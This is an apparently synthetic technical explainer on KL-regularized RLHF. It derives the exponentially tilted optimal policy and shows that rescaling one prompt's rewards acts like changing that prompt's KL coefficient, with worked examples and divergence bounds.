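# Per-prompt reward scale as an implicit KL coefficient in KL-regularized RLHF

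## KL-regularized RLHF and its solution for a single prompt

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) fine-tunes a language model to give answers people prefer. In its standard form, training maximizes reward minus a penalty for moving away from the original model, and a single coefficient, β, sets the strength of the penalty. The ideal solution depends on reward and β only through their ratio, so doubling every reward on one prompt has the same effect as halving β for that prompt. The effective penalty therefore varies with how widely each prompt's rewards are spread, even though β is the same for all prompts. Methods that rescale rewards prompt by prompt, such as GRPO, also change the effective penalty.

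### From comparisons to a reward

A prompt, x, is the text a language model receives, and a response, y, is the text it generates. The model generates a response one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, but for simplicity we consider whole responses here. For each prompt, the model assigns a probability π(y|x) to every possible response. This family of distributions is called a policy in reinforcement learning. Training begins from a model that can already follow instructions, usually because developers have fine-tuned it on example answers. A frozen copy of that model serves as the reference policy, π_ref.

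In *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Lambert (2026) divides RLHF into three steps, the first of which is training this starting model. In the second, people compare responses to the same prompt, and developers use the comparisons to fit a reward model, a network that gives each prompt and response a single score r(x,y). In the third, reinforcement learning adjusts the policy so that its responses score well.

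Comparisons are the raw material because people are poor at giving absolute scores. Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, the first work to apply RLHF to language models, found in early experiments that labelers struggled to give consistent fine-grained numbers. They asked people to pick the best of four responses instead. The more common arrangement now is a choice between two, and the usual way to turn such choices into scores is the Bradley–Terry model:

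P(y₁ preferred to y₂ | x) = σ( r(x,y₁) − r(x,y₂) ), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)).

In words, the log-odds that people prefer one response to another equal the difference between their rewards. A difference of 1 corresponds to a preference rate of 73%, and a difference of 2 to 88%. Given a dataset of chosen responses y_c and rejected responses y_r, developers fit the reward model by minimizing the average of

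−log σ( r(x,y_c) − r(x,y_r) ),

which is the negative log-likelihood of the choices people made.

This loss depends only on differences in reward between responses to the same prompt. Adding the same constant to the rewards of all the responses to a prompt doesn't change any predicted preference, so the data don't determine a prompt's absolute level of reward. Under the model, the size of a difference reflects how consistently people favor one response over the other.

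Ziegler and colleagues also fixed the overall reward scale by normalizing the reward model to have mean 0 and variance 1 over prompts from the dataset and responses from the reference policy. Because this normalization pools all the prompts, the scale can still differ from one prompt to another. The responses to one prompt might have rewards within 0.2 of each other, while those to another range over several units.

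### The penalty and the objective

Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022) point out in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* that maximizing the reward alone gives a degenerate policy, which puts all its probability on the highest-scoring response, or on several if they tie. Better exploration or a perfect reward model would not prevent this, since any probability on a lower-scoring response reduces the average reward.

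The usual remedy is a penalty on the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence from the reference policy. On one prompt this is

KL(π‖π_ref) = Σ_y π(y|x) log( π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x) ),

the average, over the policy's own responses, of how much more likely the policy makes them than the reference does (on a log scale). It is zero when the two distributions agree and positive otherwise. With natural logarithms the unit is the nat. For a sense of size, take a policy that copies the reference but discards all except the best 1% of its responses, measured by probability. Its divergence is log 100, or about 4.6 nats. The penalty is especially severe on responses that the reference would almost never give, and it is infinite if the policy gives any probability to a response the reference rules out.

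Ziegler and colleagues included the KL penalty to preserve some variety in the responses and to keep the policy near the kind of text on which the reward model is valid. In their style tasks, labelers judged only the style, so the penalty was also needed to keep the text coherent and on topic.

Putting reward and penalty together gives the RLHF objective. Training seeks the policy that maximizes

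E_x[ E_π r(x,y) − β KL(π(·|x)‖π_ref(·|x)) ],

where E_x averages over prompts and E_π over the policy's responses to each one. The coefficient β is a price, in units of reward per nat. Ziegler and colleagues used 0.1 for summarizing news articles and 0.03 for summarizing Reddit posts.

According to Lambert, most RLHF implementations in 2026 still use a penalty of this kind. But Lambert notes in *Lecture 10* of the accompanying course that many recipes for training reasoning models and agents have dropped it, including those for GLM-5 and Kimi K3. The solution below requires β > 0, so it does not cover those recipes.

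### Solving for one prompt

Suppose for now that the policy is unrestricted, meaning that it can assign any response distribution to each prompt, independently of the others. The objective is an average of terms that each involve a single prompt, so maximizing it means maximizing each term separately. How often a prompt appears in training doesn't affect its solution, as long as it appears at all.

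Fix a prompt x, then, and write out its term in full:

J_x(π) = Σ_y π(y|x) [ r(x,y) − β log( π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x) ) ].

Take out a factor of −β, and write r/β as log exp(r/β) so that it can join the other logarithm:

J_x(π) = −β Σ_y π(y|x) log( π(y|x) / [π_ref(y|x) exp(r(x,y)/β)] ).

This is almost a KL divergence. The trouble is that the expression in square brackets is not a probability distribution, since its values need not sum to 1. Call their sum Z(x):

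Z(x) = Σ_y π_ref(y|x) exp(r(x,y)/β).

Dividing by Z(x) yields a proper distribution,

π*(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) exp(r(x,y)/β) / Z(x).

The bracket in J_x equals Z(x) π*(y|x). Substituting this and separating out log Z(x), which is the same for every response, completes the divergence:

J_x(π) = −β KL(π‖π*) + β log Z(x).

Only the first term depends on the policy. A KL divergence is never negative and is zero only when its two distributions are identical, so the unique maximum is at π = π*, where the objective equals β log Z(x). *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov et al., 2023) includes a derivation of this kind in its appendix, but Ziegler and colleagues had already compared their trained policies with the same formula in 2019.

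The optimal policy π* is an exponential tilt of the reference policy. It multiplies each response's reference probability by exp(r/β), then divides by the partition function Z(x) so that the probabilities sum to 1. Korbak and colleagues interpret this formula as Bayes' rule, with the reference policy as the prior, exp(r/β) as the evidence and π* as the posterior.

Consider a prompt with only three possible responses, whose rewards are 0, 1 and 2:

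| Response | Reward | Reference | Optimum, β = 4 | Optimum, β = 1 | Optimum, β = 0.25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 0.50 | 0.41 | 0.18 | 0.001 |
| B | 1 | 0.30 | 0.32 | 0.29 | 0.027 |
| C | 2 | 0.20 | 0.27 | 0.53 | 0.972 |

At β = 1 the reweighted values are 0.50, 0.82 and 1.48, and they sum to Z = 2.79. Expected reward rises from 0.70 under the reference to 1.35. The KL divergence is 0.32 nats, so the objective is 1.35 − 0.32 = 1.03, which matches log Z as it should. The policy stays close to the reference when β is large. As β shrinks, it approaches a collapse onto the highest-reward response, which the penalty is meant to prevent.

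### The log-ratio form

Z(x) is impossible to compute exactly for a real language model, since it sums over every response the model could give. It disappears, however, from any comparison between two responses to the same prompt. Dividing π*(y₁|x) by π*(y₂|x) and taking logarithms gives

log( π*(y₁|x)/π*(y₂|x) ) = log( π_ref(y₁|x)/π_ref(y₂|x) ) + ( r(x,y₁) − r(x,y₂) )/β.

The log-odds between two responses shift by their reward difference divided by β. In the table, the log-odds of C against A rise from −0.92 to 1.08 at β = 1, a shift of 2.

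The formula gives a shift from the reference policy, which may not be large enough to make the better response the more likely one. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Equivalence of DPO and RLHF*, highlight the case where the reference strongly favors the worse response. Suppose the reference makes the worse response 20 times as likely, so that the log-odds of the better response are −3.0, and the better response has a reward 1 higher. With β = 0.5 the shift is 2, so the log-odds rise only to −1.0, and the optimal policy still gives the worse response about 2.7 times as often. The order reverses once β falls below about 0.33. Yang and colleagues do not count this as a failure of RLHF, because it is the correct trade-off for the stated objective. Still, the value of β can determine which of two answers a model is more likely to give, even when nobody disputes which is better.

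### DPO's implicit reward

Direct preference optimization (DPO), introduced by Rafailov and colleagues, rearranges the formula for π* to express the reward as r(x,y) = β log( π*(y|x)/π_ref(y|x) ) + β log Z(x). Any policy π_θ with parameters θ can therefore serve as a reward model, with β log( π_θ(y|x)/π_ref(y|x) ) as its implicit reward. The term β log Z(x) is the same for all responses to a prompt, and the Bradley–Terry model uses only reward differences, so the term cancels. For a chosen response y_c and a rejected response y_r, the resulting loss is −log σ( β log[π_θ(y_c|x)/π_ref(y_c|x)] − β log[π_θ(y_r|x)/π_ref(y_r|x)] ). Developers can minimize it directly on preference data without training a separate reward model or sampling responses during training. The coefficient β converts log-probability ratios into units of reward. Several methods that set β separately for each prompt or comparison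 start from this loss.

### Shared parameters

The solution above assumes that the policy can take any distribution on each prompt. A real network uses the same parameters for every prompt, so it cannot adjust its distribution on one without affecting others. Training therefore aims for π* but need not reach it. The network also has far fewer parameters than a prompt has possible continuations. In their style experiments, Ziegler and colleagues used a model with 774 million parameters to generate 24-token continuations from a vocabulary of 50,257, which allows about 10^113 continuations per prompt. Korbak and colleagues warn that a network may be unable to represent the posterior.

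The whole objective is the average of the completed form of J_x over prompts, so it equals −β E_x KL(π_θ‖π*) plus a term that does not depend on θ. Training a restricted network therefore means searching for the parameters that minimize the average divergence from the per-prompt targets. When the network cannot match all of these targets, a closer fit on some prompts comes with a worse fit on others.

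*Why DPO is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It* (Gopalan, Ray Chowdhury and Banerjee, 2025) gives an example with one prompt and three responses, y₁, y₂ and y₃, whose rewards are 2, 3 and 1. The reference policy is uniform. The policy has a single parameter θ and assigns the responses probabilities proportional to e^θ, e^(−θ) and 1. The tilted optimum ranks y₂ first, y₁ second and y₃ third. No value of θ can produce that ranking, because raising either y₁ or y₂ above y₃ pushes the other below it.

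DPO can even produce a policy worse than the reference. Gopalan and colleagues show that DPO projects the true reward onto the set of implicit rewards the network can express, weighting each pair of responses by how often it occurs in the data. If most of the comparisons in the example are between the first and third responses, DPO makes θ positive. The policy then favors the second-best response, and its expected reward falls below that of the reference. This happens even with unlimited data that follow the Bradley–Terry model exactly.

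Ziegler and colleagues got more encouraging results with reinforcement learning in an early experiment. They trained a 124-million-parameter model on a known reward, the log-odds a classifier gave that a text was positive. They estimated the optimum by drawing many continuations from the reference policy and reweighting them by exp(r/β). After training on 2 million continuations, the number used in their main experiments, the policy was still well short of the best reward available at the same divergence. Longer training closed most of the gap. They could make the comparison only at modest divergences, because a strongly tilted optimum puts most of its probability on responses that the reference almost never produces, and sampling enough of them became impractical.

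Ziegler and colleagues found that runs with the same β, differing only in their random seed, sometimes ended with quite different divergences from the reference. In some experiments they therefore chose a target divergence, such as 10 nats for positive sentiment, and used a controller that raised or lowered β during training to reach it. The controller acted on the average divergence over prompts, so it did not determine how divergence varied from prompt to prompt.

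## Why reward scale changes the solution and an offset does not

Suppose the rewards on a prompt x change from r(x,y) to a(x) r(x,y) + b(x). The offset b(x) adds the same amount to every response's reward, and the positive factor a(x) stretches or shrinks the differences between those rewards. Both can vary from prompt to prompt. The offset does not affect the optimal policy, but scaling the rewards by a(x) has the same effect as changing the KL coefficient for that prompt.

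### Substituting into the solution

With the new rewards, the exponential tilt multiplies each reference probability by

exp( [a(x) r(x,y) + b(x)]/β ) = exp( b(x)/β ) · exp( a(x) r(x,y)/β ).

The factor exp(b(x)/β) does not depend on the response, so it also comes out of the sum that defines the partition function:

Z_new(x) = exp( b(x)/β ) Σ_y π_ref(y|x) exp( a(x) r(x,y)/β ).

Dividing one by the other cancels it. The factor a(x) stays inside the exponential, and the optimal policy is proportional to

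π_ref(y|x) exp( r(x,y)/β(x) ), where β(x) = β/a(x).

This is the solution for the original rewards with β(x) in place of β.

The objective leads to the same conclusion without solving for the policy. On one prompt it becomes

E_π[ a(x) r + b(x) ] − β KL = a(x) [ E_π r − (β/a(x)) KL ] + b(x).

Adding b(x) shifts every policy's value by the same amount, so it does not change which policy has the highest value. Multiplying all the policies' values by a(x) does not change it either, provided a(x) is positive. If a(x) = 0, all responses have the same reward and the optimum is the reference policy. A negative a(x) reverses the ranking of the responses, which no positive KL coefficient can do.

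*Direct Preference Optimization* defines two reward functions as equivalent if their difference depends only on the prompt, and shows that equivalent rewards have the same optimal policy. The converse also holds, at least for responses that the reference policy can produce, because the formula behind DPO's implicit reward recovers the reward from the optimal policy up to a constant for each prompt. At a fixed β, then, a per-prompt offset is the only change to the reward that leaves the optimal policy unchanged. Preference data cannot determine this offset, but the optimal policy does not depend on it.

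An offset can still make training harder. Reinforcement learning estimates its gradient from sampled responses, and a large constant in the reward adds noise to that estimate even though the constant's average effect is zero. *Direct Preference Optimization* warns that this variance could make learning unstable, and notes that earlier work reduced it by subtracting the reward of a human-written response to the same prompt.

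The offset b(x) must also not depend on anything the policy controls. A per-token bonus violates this condition because longer responses receive a larger total bonus. In a conversation, the model's reply can influence what the user writes next, so adding a positive constant to the rewards for some later prompts rewards the policy for steering the conversation toward them.

### A coefficient for each prompt

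The derivation above starts from one β and finds the coefficient that each prompt effectively has. The objective could also contain a different coefficient for each prompt from the start. Mao, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Don't Forget Your Reward Values*, prove a theorem that covers this case. Their penalty on a prompt is

α(x) E_π[ log π(y|x) + c(x,y) ],

where α(x) is positive and neither α nor c depends on the policy. (They write β(x,y) for c(x,y), but it is not a KL coefficient.) The optimal policy is

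π_opt(y|x) = exp( r(x,y)/α(x) − c(x,y) ) / Z(x),

where Z(x) again normalizes the probabilities. Setting c(x,y) = −log π_ref(y|x) turns the penalty into α(x) KL(π‖π_ref) and the solution into the reference policy tilted by exp(r/α(x)).

The proof completes the divergence as before. Each prompt's part of the objective equals

−α(x) KL(π‖π_opt) + α(x) log Z(x).

Because α(x) is positive, the maximum is again where the divergence is zero, no matter how much the coefficients differ between prompts. Mao and colleagues then make α(x) proportional to the prompt's reward spread, which places this choice among the methods that standardize rewards.

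### Two prompts with the same β

Consider two prompts that each have two responses, equally likely under the reference policy. On the first prompt the better response has a reward 0.5 higher than the other, and on the second it has a reward 4 higher. The optimal probability of the better response is 1/(1 + e^(−gap/β)), which gives:

| β | Reward gap 0.5 | Reward gap 4 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.512 | 0.599 |
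| 1 | 0.622 | 0.982 |
| 0.5 | 0.731 | 0.9997 |
| 0.125 | 0.982 | over 0.9999 |
| 0.1 | 0.993 | over 0.9999 |

At β = 1, the policy only somewhat favors the better response on the first prompt, but gives it with probability 0.982 on the second. The reward gap on the second prompt is eight times as large, so the first prompt needs one-eighth the β, 0.125, to reach the same probability.

The two probabilities differ most, by 0.36, when β is about 1.2. Both are close to one half when β is much larger and close to 1 when it is much smaller. At β = 0.1 both exceed 0.99, so the difference in scale no longer matters for most purposes. But the odds still differ, with the worse response appearing about once in 150 samples on the first prompt and practically never on the second. That difference could be important if the worse response is dangerous.

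The same limits hold for any number of responses. The policy approaches the reference policy as β grows, and it concentrates on the highest-reward response as β approaches zero. If several responses tie for the highest reward, they share the probability in proportion to their reference probabilities. Wang, Liu and Koike-Akino (2026) state both limits in *Temper and Tilt Lead to SLOP*, but they put the coefficient on the reward instead of the penalty, so their β is the inverse of the one here. They note that even as the penalty vanishes, the maximization covers only responses the reference policy can produce.

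### β(x) depends on the unit of reward

The optimal policy depends on the reward r and the KL coefficient β only through the ratio r/β, so we cannot separate their contributions by looking at the policy alone. We can describe the same policy as using one β with rewards on different scales across prompts, or as using different values of β with rewards on the same scale. We therefore need to choose a unit for a prompt's rewards before we can state its effective coefficient.

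For the same two prompts at β = 1, both coefficients are 1 if we leave the rewards as they are. If we measure each prompt's rewards in units of the gap between its two responses, the coefficients are 2 and 0.25. If we use the reward's standard deviation as the unit, which here is half the gap, they are 4 and 0.5. The policy is the same in each case. Changing from gaps to standard deviations doubles both coefficients and keeps their ratio at 8, but with the original rewards the ratio is 1.

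The claim that RLHF penalizes some prompts more heavily than others assumes a way of comparing rewards between prompts. The implicit KL coefficients are equal if a reward difference of 1 represents the same benefit on every prompt, but not if the best available improvement on each prompt is equally valuable. The right comparison depends on what the rewards measure, which cannot be determined from the algebra alone.

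Research on inverse reinforcement learning, which infers a reward function from observed behavior, has reached a similar conclusion. It often assumes that the observed agent is "Boltzmann-rational", meaning that it chooses actions with probability proportional to the exponential of their value divided by a temperature. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2022) shows that such behavior, at a known temperature, determines the reward except for two kinds of change. The first, potential shaping, adds the difference between a number attached to the next state and a number attached to the current one. The second moves reward between possible next states without changing its average. When a prompt ends after one response and each prompt and response has a reward, the behavior determines the reward except for an offset. It also determines the scale,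 because rescaling the reward at a known temperature would change the behavior.

*Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) shows that assuming the wrong temperature only multiplies the inferred reward by a positive constant, which does not change how it ranks policies. With any other error in the behavioral model, the inferred reward may rank some policies incorrectly.

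The result relies on a single temperature for all states. If the true temperature varies from prompt to prompt but the method assumes it is constant, each prompt's inferred reward is scaled by its own factor, which can change the ranking of policies. In the example, if the two prompts are equally common, a policy that always gets the second right and the first wrong has a higher average reward than a policy that does the opposite, because the reward gap is 4 on the second prompt and 0.5 on the first. If each prompt's rewards are divided by its gap, the two policies tie. A per-prompt scale never changes which response is best, but it changes how much success on one prompt counts against failure on another.

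### Offsets, scales and changes of shape

Practitioners use the word "normalization" for several operations that have quite different effects on the optimum:

| Change | New reward | Effect on the optimal policy |
|---|---|---|
| Offset | r + b(x) | None |
| Per-prompt scale | a(x) r | Same as using β/a(x) on that prompt |
| Global scale | a r | Same as using β/a on every prompt |
| Nonlinear increasing function | g(r) | Changes the shape of the tilt, so in general no choice of β reproduces it |

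Multiplying every reward by the same constant a has the same effect on the solution as dividing β by a. It does not make the two example prompts more alike, because one reward gap is still eight times the other. Fixing the global scale is useful because it keeps the meaning of β stable, which is why Ziegler and colleagues normalized their reward model. When they collected new human comparisons during training, they refitted the reward model 19 times, and without normalization each refit could have changed the strength of the KL penalty relative to the reward.

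Meta's report on its open chat models, *Llama 2* (2023), describes a similar step, partly to balance the reward against the KL penalty. *Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models* (2026) applies the idea when comparing several reward models. Before RLHF, the researchers ran the initial policy on all the training prompts, estimated one mean and one standard deviation for each reward model, and used them to normalize its rewards, so that a given β would have roughly the same effect with each reward model. During training, they sampled four responses per prompt, subtracted the mean reward of the four, and divided by a standard deviation computed over the whole batch. Subtracting the group's mean is an offset, while the division is a global scale that can drift from batch to batch.

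After normalization, *Llama 2* used β = 0.01 for its two smaller models and 0.005 for its two larger ones. At β = 0.01, a reward difference of one standard deviation shifts the log-odds between two responses by 100. A twentieth of a standard deviation shifts them by 5, so if the two responses were equally likely under the reference policy, the one with the higher reward gets 0.993 of their combined probability. Differences in scale can still matter at such a small coefficient, because a real prompt has an enormous number of possible responses. As β falls, the optimum keeps moving toward rarer responses with higher rewards, and it saturates only once it has reached the best of them. Training may also end well before the policy reaches its optimum, as it did in the main experiments of Ziegler and colleagues.

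*Llama 2* also transformed its rewards nonlinearly, converting reward-model scores between 0 and 1 to log-odds before normalizing them. Scores of 0.5, 0.9 and 0.99 become 0, 2.2 and 4.6. The step from 0.9 to 0.99 is less than a quarter of the step from 0.5 to 0.9 on the original scale, but slightly larger than it in log-odds. The conversion therefore strengthens the incentive to improve good responses relative to the incentive to improve mediocre ones.

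Changing β generally cannot reproduce the effect of applying a nonlinear function to the rewards. An offset and a scale both preserve the ratio between any two reward differences on a prompt, but a nonlinear function generally does not. Suppose that three responses have rewards of 0, 1 and 2, and we square them to get 0, 1 and 4. With the original rewards, the log-odds between each response and the one ranked below it shift by 1/β relative to the reference policy. With the squared rewards, the first shift is still 1/β but the second is 3/β, and no single β could produce both shifts from the original rewards.

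A nonlinear increasing transformation of the reward is not generally equivalent to a change in β, but it is when a prompt has only two reward levels. A scale and an offset can map two levels to the same new values as any increasing function, and the offset does not affect the solution. This applies to any verifiable reward of 0 or 1.

*Llama 2* illustrates another limit of global normalization. It used separate reward models for safety and helpfulness. The safety score applied if developers had tagged the prompt as likely to elicit unsafe responses, or if the safety score was below 0.15; otherwise the helpfulness score applied. The developers then normalized all the selected scores together. If the safety model spread its scores more widely than the helpfulness model, the tagged prompts would have had a lower effective KL coefficient than the others, and the shared normalization would not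 have corrected this.

### When prompts share a network

Reward scale and the KL coefficient are equivalent in their effect on the optimal distribution for each prompt. *New Desiderata for Direct Preference Optimization* (2024) notes that the formula for this distribution assumes a fully flexible policy. A network that shares parameters between prompts may be unable to match the target distribution on all of them. In that case, moving the scale between the reward and the coefficient leaves every target unchanged but changes how much each prompt counts. In the proof by Mao and colleagues, the coefficient α(x) multiplies the divergence from the target, so a prompt with a larger coefficient has more weight.

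Suppose that the two example prompts are equally common and that the network is so limited that it must give the better response the same probability on both. The best compromise is then the average of the two targets' log-odds, 0.5 and 4, weighted by each prompt's coefficient.

With the original reward scales and β = 1, both prompts have the same weight, and the compromise has log-odds of 2.25, or a probability of 0.905. If both gaps are 1 and the coefficients are 2 and 0.25, the targets are still 0.622 and 0.982, but the first prompt has eight times the weight of the second. The compromise then falls to log-odds of 0.89, or a probability of 0.709.

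Dividing a prompt's rewards by some number is equivalent to multiplying its KL coefficient by that number only when the policy is unrestricted. An offset leaves the solution unchanged even when the network can represent only some policies, because it adds the same constant to the objective for every policy.

### Reward scale as an inverse temperature

The idea is older than RLHF. Wang and colleagues trace the tilted distribution to information theory work from 1966 and 1975 on finding the distribution closest to a given one under a constraint. In control theory, Emanuel Todorov introduced linearly solvable Markov decision processes in 2006. In these problems, the controller is penalized by the KL divergence between the system's behavior under control and its behavior without control. The uncontrolled behavior plays the same role as the reference policy in RLHF.

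Maximum-entropy reinforcement learning, a closely related approach, adds α times the policy's entropy, a measure of how random its choices are, to the reward. For a finite set of N actions, the entropy equals log N minus the policy's KL divergence from the uniform distribution, so the added term is a KL penalty with a uniform reference policy, apart from a constant. Setting c(x,y) = 0 in the theorem above gives the maximum-entropy solution for a single decision, with probabilities proportional to exp(r/α).

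This is the Boltzmann distribution of statistical physics, with reward in place of negative energy, which is why α is called the temperature. *Thermodynamics of Reinforcement Learning Curricula* (2026) extends the analogy to whole sequences of actions, where a higher total reward makes a sequence more likely. In physics, doubling both the energies and the temperature also leaves the distribution unchanged.

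*Soft Actor-Critic* (Haarnoja, Zhou et al., 2018) uses this equivalence in an algorithm for continuous control tasks, such as making a simulated robot walk. It leaves the temperature out of most of its formulas and adjusts the reward scale instead, since dividing the reward by the temperature has the same effect.

Haarnoja and colleagues tested several reward scales on a simulated four-legged robot. When the rewards were too small, the policy became nearly uniform and failed to exploit them. When the rewards were too large, the robot learned quickly at first, but its policy then became almost deterministic and settled on a poor solution because it explored too little. They reported that reward scale was the only setting they needed to tune in practice, and that the best value differed between environments.

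*Learning to Walk via Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2018) explains that scaling the reward does not change the optimal policy in ordinary reinforcement learning, but that a maximum-entropy method needs a suitable scale for each environment and can perform much worse without one. Scale matters when the objective combines the reward with an entropy or KL term, because that term does not scale with the reward.

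*Soft Actor-Critic Algorithms and Applications* (2018) replaced the hand-tuned scale with a temperature that adjusts automatically until the policy's average entropy reaches a target. *SACn* (2025) later described the method as maximizing expected reward subject to a lower bound on entropy. If the rewards double, the temperature can double and the policy stays the same. The controller that Ziegler and colleagues used for β compensates for reward scale in a similar way, but only for the training set as a whole. A researcher training a single robot can choose a reward scale for that task, but an RLHF dataset contains thousands of different tasks that share one β.

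*KL-Regularised Q-Learning* (Brown, Wells and colleagues, 2025) connects this literature to language models. It treats KL-regularized learning as a generalization of entropy-regularized learning and calls the KL coefficient a temperature. It also shows that, if later tokens are not discounted, the penalty is the same whether we treat a whole response as one action or each token as a separate action. The KL divergence for the response is then the expected sum of the divergences for its tokens. Rescaling a prompt's rewards therefore changes the effective KL coefficient by the same factor at every token.

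This temperature is different from the sampling temperature that users can often set. Sampling whole responses at temperature T raises each response's probability to the power 1/T and renormalizes. Applied to the optimal policy, this gives probabilities proportional to π_ref^(1/T) exp( r/(βT) ), so lowering T sharpens the reference policy as well as strengthening the reward. If two responses have the same reward but the reference policy produces one nine times as often as the other, the ratio stays at 9 to 1 for every β but becomes 81 to 1 at a sampling temperature of 0.5. Wang and colleagues make the two adjustments separately, with an exponent on the reference policy and a coefficient on the reward. Multiplying a prompt's rewards by a constant changes only the coefficient.

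## How far the policy moves on each prompt

Scaling up a prompt's rewards has the same effect as lowering β for that prompt, so it moves the optimal policy further from the reference. How much further depends on the rewards that the reference policy's responses earn. While the policy stays close to the reference, the KL divergence depends almost entirely on the standard deviation of those rewards, and doubling the standard deviation roughly quadruples the divergence. Once the policy has moved far from the reference, the divergence depends more on how often the reference policy produces the highest-reward responses.

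### A formula for the divergence

Take one prompt and write λ = 1/β, so that a larger λ means a stronger tilt toward high rewards. Let

K(λ) = log E_ref[ exp(λr) ],

where E_ref averages over the reference policy's responses. This is the logarithm of the partition function Z(x), and statisticians know it as the cumulant generating function of the reward. The optimal policy gives each response exp(λr − K(λ)) times its reference probability. Its KL divergence is the average of the logarithm of that factor over its own responses, so

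KL = λ E_λ[r] − K(λ),

where E_λ averages over the optimal policy at tilt λ. The expected reward in this expression is the slope of K, because

K′(λ) = E_ref[ r exp(λr) ] / E_ref[ exp(λr) ] = E_λ[r].

The divergence is therefore λK′(λ) − K(λ). *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun et al., 2025) derives this formula and describes it as a standard result for distributions of this type.

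Differentiating once more, the two K′ terms cancel and leave

dKL/dλ = λ K″(λ) = λ Var_λ(r),

where Var_λ(r) is the variance of the reward under the optimal policy at tilt λ. A variance is never negative, so the divergence never falls as the tilt strengthens. It keeps rising as long as the policy's responses still differ in reward, and it levels off when they no longer do.

Each prompt has a single path of optimal policies that starts at the reference, and the scale of the rewards determines how far along it the policy moves. Limiting a prompt's KL divergence instead of penalizing it gives the same path. Yang, Salamatian and colleagues (2024) show in *Asymptotics of Language Model Alignment* that the best policy within a given limit is also an exponential tilt of the reference, with λ chosen so that the divergence equals the limit.

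### The quadratic rule

Let σ(x) be the reward spread of a prompt, meaning the standard deviation of the reward over the reference policy's responses to it. (The Bradley–Terry formula uses the same letter for an unrelated function.) When the tilt is weak, the optimal policy is close to the reference, so Var_λ(r) is close to σ(x)². Integrating λσ(x)² from 0 to 1/β gives

KL ≈ σ(x)² / (2β²).

The expected reward rises by about σ(x)²/β. Both this gain and the policy's KL divergence from the reference policy grow with the square of the reward spread σ(x), so a prompt with ten times the spread of another has about a hundred times the KL divergence.

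The rule is the first term of a series. Including the next term multiplies the rule's prediction by 1 + (2/3) × skewness × σ(x)/β, where skewness is that of the rewards and is negative when the longer tail is on the low side. For *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) sampled 8,192 responses to each test prompt from a 4-billion-parameter model and scored them with a 70-billion-parameter reward model. On the four prompts whose scores they examined, skewness was between −0.75 and −0.22. For the most skewed of the four, a creative-writing prompt, the correction lowers the predicted divergence by 10% when σ(x)/β is 0.2 and by 25% when it is 0.5. Above 0.5, later terms of the series start to matter too.

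### Gaussian rewards

If the rewards on a prompt follow a Gaussian distribution, the quadratic rule is exact at every β. Multiplying a Gaussian density by exp(λr) shifts its mean by λσ² and leaves its variance unchanged, so

reward gain = σ²/β and KL = σ²/(2β²).

At β = 1, on a prompt with a spread of 1, the policy's average reward rises by 1 and its KL divergence from the reference policy is 0.5 nats. This average exceeds the reward of 84% of the reference policy's responses. On a prompt with a spread of 2, the average reward rises by 4, which is two standard deviations for that prompt, and the divergence is 2 nats. This average exceeds the reward of 98% of the reference responses. The penalty, β times the KL divergence, always cancels half of the reward gain.

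Since the variance never shrinks, the divergence grows without limit as β falls, which soon becomes unrealistic. At the coefficient of 0.01 that Meta chose for its smaller Llama 2 models, a prompt with a spread of 0.3 would have an average reward 30 standard deviations above the reference mean and a divergence of 450 nats. We have no reason to expect a reward model's scores to follow a Gaussian that far into its tail.

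### Two reward levels

At the other extreme are prompts on which every response earns one of two rewards. Suppose that the reference policy earns the higher reward with probability p, and that the two rewards differ by a gap g. The tilt multiplies the odds of the higher reward by exp(g/β), so its new probability, q, satisfies

q/(1 − q) = exp(g/β) × p/(1 − p).

The relative probabilities of responses with the same reward do not change. The divergence therefore depends only on p and q:

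KL = q log(q/p) + (1 − q) log( (1 − q)/(1 − p) ).

The two example prompts from the previous section have this form, with p = 0.5. Call the one with a reward gap of 0.5 the narrow prompt and the one with a gap of 4 the wide prompt. Their reward spreads are 0.25 and 2. This table compares their divergences, in nats, with the quadratic rule:

| β | Narrow prompt | Quadratic rule | Wide prompt | Quadratic rule |
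|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.0003 | 0.0003 | 0.0196 | 0.0200 |
| 1 | 0.030 | 0.031 | 0.603 | 2.0 |
| 0.5 | 0.111 | 0.125 | 0.690 | 8.0 |
| 0.125 | 0.603 | 2.0 | 0.693 | 128 |

The wide prompt's spread is eight times the narrow prompt's, so the quadratic rule predicts 64 times the divergence. At β = 10, the actual ratio is 63. At β = 1, it is 20, because the rule still works for the narrow prompt but overstates the wide prompt's divergence by more than a factor of three. By β = 0.125, the ratio is only 1.15.

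The quadratic rule fails on the wide prompt because it holds the reward variance in the derivative at 4, its value under the reference policy. Under the optimal policy at β = 1, which gives the better response 98.2% of the time, the variance is 0.28.

### The ceiling

No policy on the wide prompt's path can have a divergence above log 2, or 0.693 nats. In general, only the responses tied for the highest reward remain as β approaches zero. If the reference policy produces one of these responses with total probability π_ref(best), the optimal policy makes each of them 1/π_ref(best) times as likely. The divergence therefore approaches

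−log π_ref(best),

and since it never falls as the tilt strengthens, this is also the most it can be at any β.

For a verifiable reward of 1 or 0, π_ref(best) is the reference policy's success rate. The ceiling is 0.11 nats for a problem it solves 90% of the time and 4.6 nats for one it solves 1% of the time. Multiplying the rewards by a thousand would not raise either ceiling.

A prompt whose highest reward goes to one long response has a much higher ceiling. If that response has 200 tokens and the reference policy gives each a probability of one half, the ceiling is 139 nats. A learned reward rarely produces exact ties, so the optimum can keep moving over a very large range of β.

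How quickly it moves depends on the shape of the upper tail. Khalaf and colleagues work out the case of rewards spread evenly between 0 and 1, for which

KL = λ/(1 − e^(−λ)) − 1 − log( (e^λ − 1)/λ ).

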